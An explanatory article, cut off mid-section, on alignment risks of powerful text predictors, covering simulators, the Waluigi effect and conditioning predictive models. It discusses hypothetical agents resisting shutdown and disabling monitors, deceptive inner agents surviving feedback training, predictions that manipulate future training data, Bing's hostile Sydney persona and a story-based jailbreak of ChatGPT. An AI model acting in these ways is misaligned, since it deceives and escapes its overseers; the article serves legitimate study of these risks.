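# Risks of powerful predictive models: simulators, conditioning and oracle concerns after GPT-3

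## What changed when text predictors became the strongest AI

A predictive model estimates what someone will observe, such as the next word of a document or the next frame of a video. Language models start out as predictive models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, which could write essays, translate and do arithmetic without special training in any of them. Most theory in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, concerned a different kind of machine, so researchers spent the next few years working out what a very powerful predictor would be like and how it might still do harm. The leading systems of 2026 still begin as text predictors, though companies now retrain them heavily to act as assistants and agents.

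### The agent that researchers expected

Before 2020, most alignment writing assumed that powerful AI would be an agent, a system that selects actions for their effects on some goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard picture. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a keystroke. In reinforcement learning, the training method they had in mind, it also receives a number called the reward, and its objective is to get the most reward over time. The dangers come from this objective, which may give the agent an incentive to stop people from switching it off if it can collect reward only while running, and to disable whatever monitors it if it could score better by cheating. Leike and colleagues thought reinforcement learning could cover essentially every valuable task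 on a computer, so it was reasonable to expect the strongest AI to take this form.

Some researchers looked for safer designs, such as the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed this design. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected the same year that such discussions still assumed an agent, though one confined to a box. He described a tool AI instead, modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, whereas an agent would also carry out the plan (reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, had already answered a similar suggestion. He argued that finding good answers to hard questions takes a powerful search, and that a machine needs goals to direct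 the search (quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*). The essayist Gwern argued that tools would be less capable and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves (recounted in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*). Nobody in this dispute had a general-purpose system to examine, so Karnofsky reasoned from existing software and his critics from what intelligence seemed to require.

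### How a text predictor learns and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token, while a 12-word German example sentence in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) is split into 27 tokens. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

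Pre-training sets the parameters. Developers gather a huge body of text: 40 gigabytes from the internet for GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and over 15 trillion tokens for a later model such as Llama 3.1. They then run the network through it. At each position the network outputs its probabilities, the training program looks up which token really came next, and from the probability *p* of that token it computes a penalty, the log loss:

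loss = −ln *p*

A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real token more probable. Researchers call this method self-supervised learning because the correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for". Suppose the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the document continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

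Losses also add up along a text. If the document did continue with "all", and the model now gives 0.77 to "the", which is again correct, the second loss is 0.26 and the total is 1.08. That total equals minus the logarithm of 0.44 × 0.77, the probability the model gave to the two words together. Lowering the total loss therefore means giving whole real documents a higher probability. Over many documents, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, which makes log loss a proper scoring rule.

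Predicting text well takes knowledge. A model needs some arithmetic to put a high probability on the right ending of "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to complete a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*.

To generate text, a program runs the predictor in a loop. It chooses one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so it chooses "all" 44% of the time. It then adds that token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. Each token is conditioned on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. The text a user supplies at the start is called the prompt. If the prompt contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by a marker for the answer, "Charles" becomes a likely next token and "Darwin" a likely one after it, because the training data contain many lists of questions with answers.

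A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model, and it only continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, a stage that Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning. They then train it towards responses that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Post-training therefore reintroduces reward, which pre-training doesn't use. Most of the early analyses concern base models, and how far they apply to post-trained models is disputed.

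### Inner alignment, outer alignment and myopia

Alignment researchers did have some vocabulary that applied to any trained system, including predictors. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of it. The paper describes training as a search for parameter settings that score well on a chosen measure, the base objective. The trained network may be a bundle of rules of thumb, or it may run a search of its own. If it runs a search, it has an internal goal that no programmer wrote, called the mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below"). Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

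Hubinger and colleagues' toy example of an inner failure is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, so training cannot distinguish between the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may competently head for the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues did not think that the systems of 2019 contained dangerous optimizers of this kind, and they called the conditions that produce them very poorly understood.

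A text predictor's base objective is log loss. Outer alignment looks doubtful because few people want likely text for its own sake. For example, a perfect predictor of a medical forum would reproduce the forum's mistakes. Inner alignment depends on whether the network computes its best predictions or pursues some other goal that happened to give a low loss on the training data.

Much of the later work also depends on the idea of myopia. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction possible, without changing early outputs to make later predictions easier. Suppose a story reaches a point where 60 percent of such stories continue with a conversation that is hard to predict, and 40 percent with a character reciting a nursery rhyme that the model has memorised. A myopic predictor gives those probabilities,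 but a non-myopic one might give the rhyme more than 40 percent, because once the rhyme began, each further token would add almost no loss. This shift gains nothing during ordinary pre-training, because the next text comes from the real document whatever the model predicted. It could help only if the model's outputs affected what it had to predict next.

### The first reactions

Gurkenglas, a pseudonymous user of the online forum LessWrong, where much alignment research first appears, was among the first to ask what a much better text predictor would mean for alignment. In *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), Gurkenglas proposed letting a future model write one half of a Turing test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge could not tell the model from a person, people could use the model to simulate many copies of a safety researcher, who would consult one another and work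 on the alignment problem. Running each copy would take far less computation than training the model. Gurkenglas was attracted to this as a route to superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", agents that push the world towards whatever scores highest on a fixed measure.

A commenter objected that a superintelligent network might produce a harmful output to bring about many later runs in which its loss would be perfect. Gurkenglas replied that training rewards only immediate accuracy, and that once training is over there is no loss left to reduce. The commenter came to think the worry was better described as one about inner optimizers. Gurkenglas is right about what training rewards, but that doesn't guarantee anything about what training might produce inside the network, which is the problem of inner alignment.

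Steven Byrnes gave the idea a fuller treatment that August. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, built by prediction alone. Reinforcement learning shapes a model of the world and a channel for acting on it together. Prediction, Byrnes argued, yields more or less the bare world model, and people can decide afterwards how to draw answers from it. He thought the result would be a safe oracle under four constraints:

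- The system only answers questions.
- People ask it only about situations in which its own answers play no part, for example how someone might design a better solar cell if no AGI existed.
- Developers fix the training data and their order in advance, and freeze the model after training.
- Answers come through the existing prediction interface, not a new one built into the model.

Byrnes used "safe" in the narrow sense that the system would not use its knowledge to plan towards effects in the real world. He argued that each gradient descent update makes the model more likely to have been right about a token it has already seen. Nothing in that process favours a strategy of making future data easier to predict, and if one arose by chance, later updates would be as likely to discard it as to keep it.

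Within two weeks, Byrnes found a weak point in the assumption that the training data is fixed, and his follow-up post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, drops it. Suppose developers ask the system to name a promising solar cell material, then train it on journal articles about whatever it names. Suppose also that papers on pyrite are confusing and papers on hematite are clear. A predictor already has to look ahead somewhat, since whether "a" or "an" follows "I bought" depends on the word after. If it picks the continuation that is most coherent as a whole, it might answer "hematite" because clearer articles would follow. It would then be choosing its answer partly for the effect on its own future inputs, as an agent does.

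A commenter called interstice pointed out that a consistent predictor would not make this mistake. If an article on pyrite is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", the probabilities of all possible pyrite articles add up to one, so their strangeness is no evidence against the answer. A model that samples from its own probabilities would say "pyrite" as often as it judged pyrite likely. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that practical systems would be so consistent, since they might compare a handful of candidate stories by rules of thumb. He left it as a homework problem whether GPT-style models show the effect, and the exchange ended without an experiment. It did narrow the issue, since the danger depends on feedback from outputs to inputs and on how the system picks its answers, and log loss alone does not create it. Byrnes later marked his original safety argument as less certain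 and said the direction no longer excited him. Current commercial assistants do not keep to the constraints either, as they run software and take actions for their users.

GPT-3 made the mismatch with older theory visible. In *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?*, a LessWrong reader asked what goals, utility functions, deception and escape from boxes had to do with a huge text-prediction model, in which the reader could see "none of these things". One reply was that much of the work did apply, but GPT-3 was too weak to show the problems, and safety research is meant to prepare for stronger systems. Another contributor compared some alignment theorists to ancient Greek philosophers who reason about the gods and then, on meeting something wholly alien, treat it like Zeus or Athena. These replies could both be right, since a new kind of system can pose an old danger in a way that the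 old theory did not describe.

These exchanges raised three questions. The first is what the model imitates. A commenter on *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* imagined giving a superhuman language model the opening words "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is", but the people whose text such a model has learned to predict do not have the solution. Byrnes had already listed this difficulty among his open problems, since a predictor reproduces what flawed humans would say, whether or not it is true. The second question is how predictions affect the world once people act on them or feed the results back into training. The third is what the trained network is inside. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues still listed nine candidates, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of various humans, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

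## Language models as simulators of many agents

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the LessWrong essay *Simulators* proposed a new category for GPT-3 and later models. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, researchers who had used GPT-3 to generate continuous texts of up to hundreds of pages, wrote it under the pseudonym janus. They argued that a text predictor whose predictions kept improving without limit would become a simulator, a model that generates text by predicting one step after another. They called the characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra (singular: simulacrum).

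### A law and the things that move under it

The essay's argument depends on comparing a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws never change, but what happens under them depends on the starting conditions. They govern both a falling rock and a person with plans, but have no plans themselves. The trained model corresponds to the laws, and the text so far corresponds to the state of the world. Each token the model adds moves that state forward by one step. A character in a story lasts through many such steps, as a person lasts through many moments in the physical world.

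If a language model simulates many agents, a test measures how it performs with a particular prompt. The model is like the laws of physics, which govern both the student who fails an exam and the one who passes. GPT-3 may therefore answer a question wrongly with one prompt and correctly with another. Users had raised its accuracy at sorting lists by 400 percent by phrasing the task as Python code, and its score on a benchmark by up to 30 percent by reordering the examples in the prompt.

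### Why the older categories did not fit

Scott Alexander (2023) writes in *Janus Simulators* that theorists in the 2010s sorted possible AIs into agents, oracles and genies. A genie carries out an order and waits for the next one. janus considered these types and two more, the tool and the copy of a human demonstrator, and concluded that GPT could behave like any of them without being one.

GPT-3 can write like an agent. Given a prompt about a smuggler, it will plan the route and the bribes. But the goal belongs to the smuggler and disappears when the scene changes, and the same model will also write the part of the customs officer who catches him. In GPT, the trained network is distinct from the agent people observe. Older theory had assumed, mostly without saying so, that the two were the same, as they are in a program trained to win at chess.

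janus doubted a suggestion, based on a remark by Gwern, that GPT could be described as an agent whose only goal is to play roles well. An agent with that goal would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off, since all three would help it reach the goal. janus saw no sign of this in GPT and no reason in its training to expect it. janus compared adding such a role-player to adding an agent behind physics who cares only about moving the universe along correctly.

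An oracle is supposed to give true answers, but GPT also reproduces the fiction, jokes and mistakes of the people who wrote its training text. janus also thought that treating models as oracles led people to judge them by single answers, when much of their ability appears only over many steps. For example, a model prompted for an article from the far future that solves the alignment problem has to produce the solution in the order a finished article would present it, which is probably a bad order for working it out.

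GPT doesn't fit the tool category because a tool such as Google Maps serves one task, and nobody trained GPT for any particular task. A genie is defined by following orders, but for GPT this is one of many patterns in human writing. Behaviour cloning, the last candidate, means training a program to copy a demonstrator's actions. This describes GPT's training method well enough, but it suggests that there is one demonstrator and that the copy can never do better. Most prompts describe situations that no author in the data wrote about. The Decision Transformer, a model trained on sequences of random actions, could still produce very good play because it had learned which actions go with which results.

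### What prediction training rewards

The older orthogonality thesis in alignment holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus added the premise that a model can in principle predict any such agent, and concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. janus called this the prediction orthogonality thesis. There is no lower limit on skill, so a strong model can still predict a beginner's blunders at chess, though a weak one cannot work out a grandmaster's moves. The thesis covers only what is possible, so it doesn't identify which agents a particular model has learned to simulate. It also assumes inner alignment.

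A single language model can write both sides of a negotiation when its prompt introduces Dana, who wants £5,000 for her car, and Lee, who hopes to pay £4,000. The same parameters give a high probability to remarks about the new tyres when Dana speaks and to remarks about rust when Lee does.

Now suppose Dana offers £4,500, and 30 percent of buyers in documents like this one accept at this point. A model that gives Lee's acceptance a probability of 0.3 has an average log loss of 0.61. A model that favoured the outcome Dana wants and gave it 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.64, so training would push the probability back towards 0.3. Favouring the outcome Lee wants would also raise the loss. The model has to represent both goals to predict what each person says, but it pursues neither, and it will give some probability to an event that neither person wants, such as Dana's sister refusing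 to allow the sale.

Pre-training also does not reward a model for influencing the text, as Byrnes had argued in 2019, because the training program never samples the model's own output and then scores what follows. janus gave this as the reason a better predictor need not become a more determined agent.

The argument stops holding when something judges the model's own output. janus's example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network is scored on its own images, so it scores better by avoiding whatever it draws badly. One such network, trained on anime characters, always drew them in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. janus expected a text version to steer conversations away from topics that might expose it as a machine. The argument also does not cover reinforcement learning in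 post-training, which samples whole responses and scores them. It weakens when developers include a model's outputs in later training data.

Even in pre-training, gradient descent shapes the computation at an early token partly to help later predictions, because a mechanism called attention lets the computation at later tokens look up earlier results. Janus noted this, and a commenter later pressed the point. Training therefore rewards the network for preparing information that later predictions can use, but not for distorting the early prediction, since the later tokens come from the document whatever the model predicts. None of this settles the problem of inner alignment.

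### Evidence that models represent their authors

Academic researchers reached a similar view. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of the text's likely author and use them to guide what it generates. He tested this by training a small language model on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by a single author without identifying the author's type.

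Of the articles the trained model generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and 36 percent only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A articles, it generated A statements 89 percent of the time. The network had therefore inferred the hidden author's type and was using it to generate text. The model's articles contradicted one another, however, and Andreas concluded that beliefs exist only for the authors it models.

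Real text is much messier than this, but Andreas found a comparable case in earlier work by Alec Radford and colleagues, who had trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single neuron whose activity predicted whether a review was favourable with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that neuron high or low made the generated reviews positive or negative. Andreas also opened his paper with a passage in which GPT-3 contradicted itself, writing that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them as a child. No author with consistent beliefs would write that, so real models infer their authors only roughly.

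Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, restated the simulator view for a scientific audience. Two of the three authors are janus, so the paper is not independent support for that view. They describe a chatbot as an improvising performer who keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. In their test, based on the game of 20 questions, a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, asks it to reveal the object, and then regenerates that last reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that lets students see this for themselves by playing a shortened version of the game.

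Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could settle on an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they reply, so the test applies best to models that answer directly. Shanahan and colleagues also use role-play to explain some falsehoods. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France is the champion. On their account, it is playing a person who is well informed as of 2018, so it is neither lying nor mistaken in the way a person would be.

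The best recent evidence compares base models with their post-trained versions. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture over possible speakers. Given a conversation *c*, the probability of the next remark *u* is a sum over speakers *z*:

P(*u* | *c*) = Σ P(*u* | *c*, *z*) × P(*z* | *c*)

The context makes some speakers more likely than others, and each speaker makes some remarks more likely. In one study, seven open models, each with an instruction-tuned version, continued human conversations from five collections. The base models predicted what people said about as well as they predicted their own samples. The instruction-tuned versions assigned very high probability to their own outputs and much less to the human remarks. This shows that base models match the range of human speakers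 well and that post-training narrows that range. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, since any sufficiently accurate predictor would pass the same test.

### Harm without a harmful goal

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), which janus cites, the LessWrong user Veedrac argued that a simulator can be unsafe even if it has no goals. Veedrac imagines a very capable GPT with no wants, no memory between runs and no concept of itself as a real machine. Its owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

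The model could write this program without a secret plan, just by inferring that language models can turn ideas into code and that a helpful assistant might make use of that. The owner in the story never runs the program, but Veedrac describes what could happen if he did. Most likely it would crash or place some annoying orders. In the worst case, one of the many copies detects that they are badly coordinated and writes a better controlling program. Others add error handling and a shared database, and the system keeps getting better at acquiring paperclips. The resulting agent lies outside the model, in the programs that keep calling it. Veedrac argues that a system very good at finding effective answers is dangerous because building an agent is often an effective answer.

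A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that it treats agency as independent of optimisation power, which is false on any reasonable definition of the two. The model in its story has also had extra training to be helpful and has better intuition than any human, whereas a pure predictor of human text would suggest something closer to what a person would. Neither objection changes the basic point that a program can do harm whatever produced it. Refusing to run the code was an obvious precaution in 2022, but developers now build products in which models routinely write and run code. Shanahan and colleagues similarly conclude that once a model's role-play has real effects through email and web tools, it matters little whether the agent was only playing.

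### The Waluigi argument

The simulator frame also suggests that asking a model for a good character could bring out a bad one. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named this idea after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get it to show the exact opposite.

Nardo assumes that a model blends all the characters who could have produced the text so far, and that each new line shifts their weights roughly as Bayes' rule requires. A prompt works by making unwanted characters unlikely. Describing an assistant as honest and well informed helps, because such people often answer correctly. But excessive praise can backfire, because giving the assistant an IQ of 9,000 makes the text look like bad fiction, in which supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is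 completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the text, and such sentences are common in fiction.

Now suppose a prompt in which Alice questions Bob, and Bob insists that he hates croissants. A reader might take Bob at his word, or might suspect a croissant lover living under a tyranny. Nardo gives three reasons why the model should take the second possibility seriously:

- Rules tend to appear near violations. A forum that forbids any discussion of pink elephants has probably had some.
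- A detailed character takes a lot of information to specify, but its opposite then takes very little more, since only the signs of its traits change.
- Stories usually pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse qualities.

Nardo then conjectured that long conversations end with the model playing the bad character. A secret croissant lover can praise bacon for as long as necessary, so loyal lines never rule him out. But a sincere croissant hater would never join the croissant rebellion, so one rebellious line rules out the sincere hater for good. If such a line has some chance of appearing at every step, it should eventually appear.

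Nardo's argument left out the fact that good behaviour is evidence of a good character, as a commenter on the post showed with a small example. In the example, Luigi always writes "A", Waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Luigi is twice as likely as Waluigi to write each "A", so after *n* of them the probability of Waluigi is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1/1025 after ten. The chance that the next letter is "B" therefore shrinks with each "A". Over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a "B" is 50 percent, the starting probability of Waluigi.

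Another commenter replied that real models have limited memory. If the model can see only the last ten letters, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1/1025, so each step has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of producing a "B", and a "B" is certain given unlimited time. If Waluigi then writes only "B", the model remains Waluigi. This rescues the conjecture in principle, but the expected wait depends on the length of the memory. With room for 100 letters instead of ten, it is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps in the same example. Nardo answered that the characters to worry about are ones who behave perfectly until a particular phrase sets them off, so good behaviour would not be evidence against them. Nardo also accepted that the change to Waluigi is not inevitable, since a model can get stuck in other ways, for example by repeating one word forever.

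The evidence offered in 2023 was thin. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had turned hostile in many published conversations and never seemed to become friendly again. But these conversations came from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly, which was unlikely to include recoveries. Nardo also got ChatGPT to break OpenAI's rules by setting up a story about a rebellion against a tyranny, which shows that story cues can lead a model to play a rule-breaking character. Showing that training for good behaviour had made this easier would require trying the same method on a model without that training.

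Nardo went further and called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that people score highly, an "irreparably inadequate" solution to alignment, because a deceptive character that gives good answers while people are scoring survives alongside the sincere one. A commenter replied that training would make things worse only if deceptive characters became more likely relative to sincere ones, and that a character who never appears during training gains no such advantage. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) adds that if a simple property and its opposite are both already common in the data, training for one should not make the other easier to find.

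A later attempt put part of the idea on a mathematical footing. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model as a blend of components whose weights add up to one. Suppose training raises Luigi's weight by δ, while the model's overall behaviour may change by at most ε. Let *v* be Luigi's profile, which records how far its log-probability for each outcome lies above or below average, and let *w* be the same for Waluigi. If Waluigi is the only component opposed to Luigi, and no component on Luigi's side loses weight, then approximately

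increase in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δ‖*v*‖² − ε‖*v*‖) / |⟨*v*, *w*⟩|

Here ‖*v*‖ is the size of Luigi's profile, and ⟨*v*, *w*⟩ measures how the two profiles line up, with a negative value for opponents. Whenever ε is smaller than δ‖*v*‖, Waluigi must grow. If behaviour has to stay almost the same, something must cancel the push towards Luigi, and under the assumptions only Waluigi can. But developers normally train a model to change its behaviour, and with a large enough ε the theorem no longer requires any Waluigi. Lee and colleagues also blend components by multiplying their probabilities, whereas Nardo takes a weighted average, so their theorem covers a different kind of mixture. They stress that their "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name parts of a mathematical model and need not match anything inside a real network. Their other main result is that, for the same small amount of change, bringing out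 the bad component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the good one alone.

The Waluigi effect is best treated as a hypothesis about some prompts and some kinds of training. A rule suggests that it may be broken, and stories have villains, so a model of human text will pick up both patterns, but it does not follow that good behaviour must eventually collapse.

### How much the frame explains

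LessWrong users reviewed *Simulators* more than a year after it appeared, and several were unimpressed. One complained that it makes explanation too easy, because people can explain anything GPT-4 writes by saying it was simulating someone who would write that. Another, habryka, compared this to predicting the chess program AlphaZero by looking for moves that lead to a win, which only restates what the program was trained to do.

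Defenders replied that the frame does make predictions, at least for base models. One can guess how such a model will continue a text by working out what kind of person or process probably wrote it and what they would write next. This rule sometimes fails, since a model writing as a mathematician still can't factor an enormous number, but it gives a good first guess. The rule also distinguishes GPT from AlphaZero. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, GPT will try to continue as Carlsen would, while AlphaZero will play the best move it can find.

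Nardo raised a harder problem, which is that the same overall probabilities can come from many different mixtures of characters, just as 10 can be 6 + 4 or 7 + 3. Until someone gives a reason to prefer one mixture, the question of how much of a model is Waluigi has no definite answer. Andreas avoided this problem in his encyclopedia because he had created the authors himself.

Habryka mainly objected that prediction often has little to do with simulating the writer. A hash is a string of characters that software can easily compute from any text but that is practically impossible to reverse. If a document prints a hash before the original text, a model reading from left to right would have to reverse the hash to predict what follows. The writer had the original all along and never needed to do this, so copying the writer's thoughts would not help the model. For the same reason, habryka rejected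 the inference that models can never exceed the people they imitate, and noted that models already contain more knowledge than any one person has.

The reply was that janus never claimed the network contains a working copy of the writer or the world. The text moves forward in time, and the network supplies the rule for each step by whatever means it has learned. One commenter compared the network to GraphCast, a weather model that learned patterns from past weather and forecasts without calculating the physics of every patch of air. This is a fair reading of most of the essay, but the essay caused some of the confusion. It describes training as recovering the "physics" behind the data, and LessWrong's page on simulator theory later stated that models learn the mechanics underlying our world. janus later described the essay's claims as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and said that people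 who found controversial claims in it had usually misread it.

The other dispute is whether "simulator" and "agent" are alternatives. *Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025) treats simulator, agent and tool as different lenses for understanding an AI. An AI might behave safely only because it simulates something safe, and it could also simulate something deceptive. The paper adds that systems in practice mix all three, in proportions that depend on how developers train them. A commenter on *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* went further, arguing that people are agents, so a model that learns to simulate people has learned to act like an agent, and instruction training then favours one type, the helpful assistant. On this view, the useful question about a deployed system is which character it enacts and how firmly. A later theory, the persona selection model, takes up that question.

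One participant in the review suggested saying that GPT "currently produces simulations" instead of "GPT is a simulator". The suggested wording describes the text that people can see, while calling GPT a simulator implies knowledge of the network's internals that nobody had, including whether a more capable model would keep behaving the same way.

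## Getting useful work from a predictor by conditioning it

A base model continues whatever document it receives, so its users can look for documents whose most likely continuation is valuable. Hubinger and colleagues turned this idea into a detailed proposal in February 2023. They assume that the trained network is a predictor of the world, and they ask how people could use it safely before anyone knows how to extract everything it has inferred. They propose giving it observations that make good human work the most likely next text. Their main example is alignment research, which they expected to raise the same difficulties as any equally hard task.

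### What the model's camera is

The proposal borrows the idea of a camera from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it has inferred. They imagined a system that predicts the footage of a camera guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, the correct prediction still shows a diamond. Choosing plans by their predicted footage would therefore be dangerous, because the plan whose footage shows the happiest people may lead to people who only look happy on camera.

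A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write about events, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens. On this view, a model that predicts this data very well has to represent both the world and the process that records it. Unlike video footage, the documents aren't in chronological order, so the model also has to infer when each text was written.

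Hubinger and colleagues reject the view that a language model simulates only the author of a text. What people write depends on their surroundings and on what other people do, so a strong predictor would need some model of those too, detailed for the author's immediate surroundings and rough for distant events. This assumes more than the simulator view needs. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment does not establish it, because inferring an author's type is much easier than inferring the state of the world.

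### From an observation to a prediction

Suppose a user wants the results of a year of research. Conditioning then works in three steps:

1. The user supplies an observation, such as a group's announcement that it has started a project, followed by the title page of its report one year later.
2. The model infers which hidden states of the world could have produced that text, including who is in the group, what they know and how the year went.
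3. The model predicts what its camera would show next, which is the body of the report.

In symbols, if *o* is the observation, *o*′ is the text that follows and *w* is a possible hidden history of the world, then

P(*o*′ | *o*) = Σ P(*o*′ | *o*, *w*) × P(*w* | *o*)

The sum runs over all the histories and has the same form as the previous section's mixture over speakers, with whole histories in place of speakers. By Bayes' rule, P(*w* | *o*) is proportional to P(*w*) × P(*o* | *w*), so a history gets more weight if it was likely to begin with and if it would probably have produced the observation.

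Conditioning on a future event can change what a model infers about the past. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on what information the model already has, which can make the result hard to foresee. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

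### Why no one can condition on a fact

A user can condition a predictor on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond actually being there. Hubinger and colleagues call the first kind of condition an observation conditional. The difference matters whenever something other than the desired fact could produce the same observation.

For example, suppose a predictor gives a 90 percent probability to the diamond staying put, 8 percent to a theft that leaves a visibly empty vault, and 2 percent to a theft in which the thief puts up a screen. Conditioning on footage of a diamond rules out only the visible theft, so the probability that the diamond is there rises to 90/92, or about 97.8 percent. If half of the screen-carrying thieves would also fool a second camera, conditioning on its footage as well raises the probability to 90/91, or about 98.9 percent. More cameras can raise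 it further, but it can't reach 100 percent while some possible thief could fool them all.

The same holds for text. A user can condition on a newspaper reporting that a treaty has been signed, but the report may be wrong or forged. Adding a web address helps, but the address is also an observation, and someone could have faked it. The method therefore depends on finding observations that the fact the user wants would explain far better than any alternative.

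### Two titles for the same paper

Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version of this on a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, set to always pick the most probable token. They first gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, and that the first step was to define the system's goals. This is a reasonable prediction, since a paper with that title probably would not contain a solution.

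They then put the words "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, a reference to the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. This time the model wrote an introduction stating that the report "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and would set out principles and strategies. The added words made a serious attempt, or at least the appearance of one, more likely. The text contained no solution, and a reader can't tell from such a text whether it is the best the model could do.

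The evidence is also weak. Each result came from a single sample, the model had already been post-trained, and adding "ARC Technical Report" did not seem to work on the base model. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the ARC label, but Hubinger and colleagues dropped that example because, after further tests, they were unsure the effect was real.

A recent case shows a similar gap between what a model first attempts and what it can do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee asked it to try again and mostly sent messages such as "keep going".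 Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent.

Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical at first because it had learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. If so, its first response resembled GPT-3.5's continuation of the bare title, in that both were likely text but worse than the model could produce. But the second attempt also ran for a day and a half with about 60 copies of Claude working together, so the encouragement can't be the only reason it went better. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone asked Claude to predict a human mathematician.

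### The present or the future

The most ambitious use of conditioning would be to obtain research from the future. A user might ask for the posts that will appear in 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. To make a real forecast, the model would have to predict how the field might develop until then, and people could read the results decades early.

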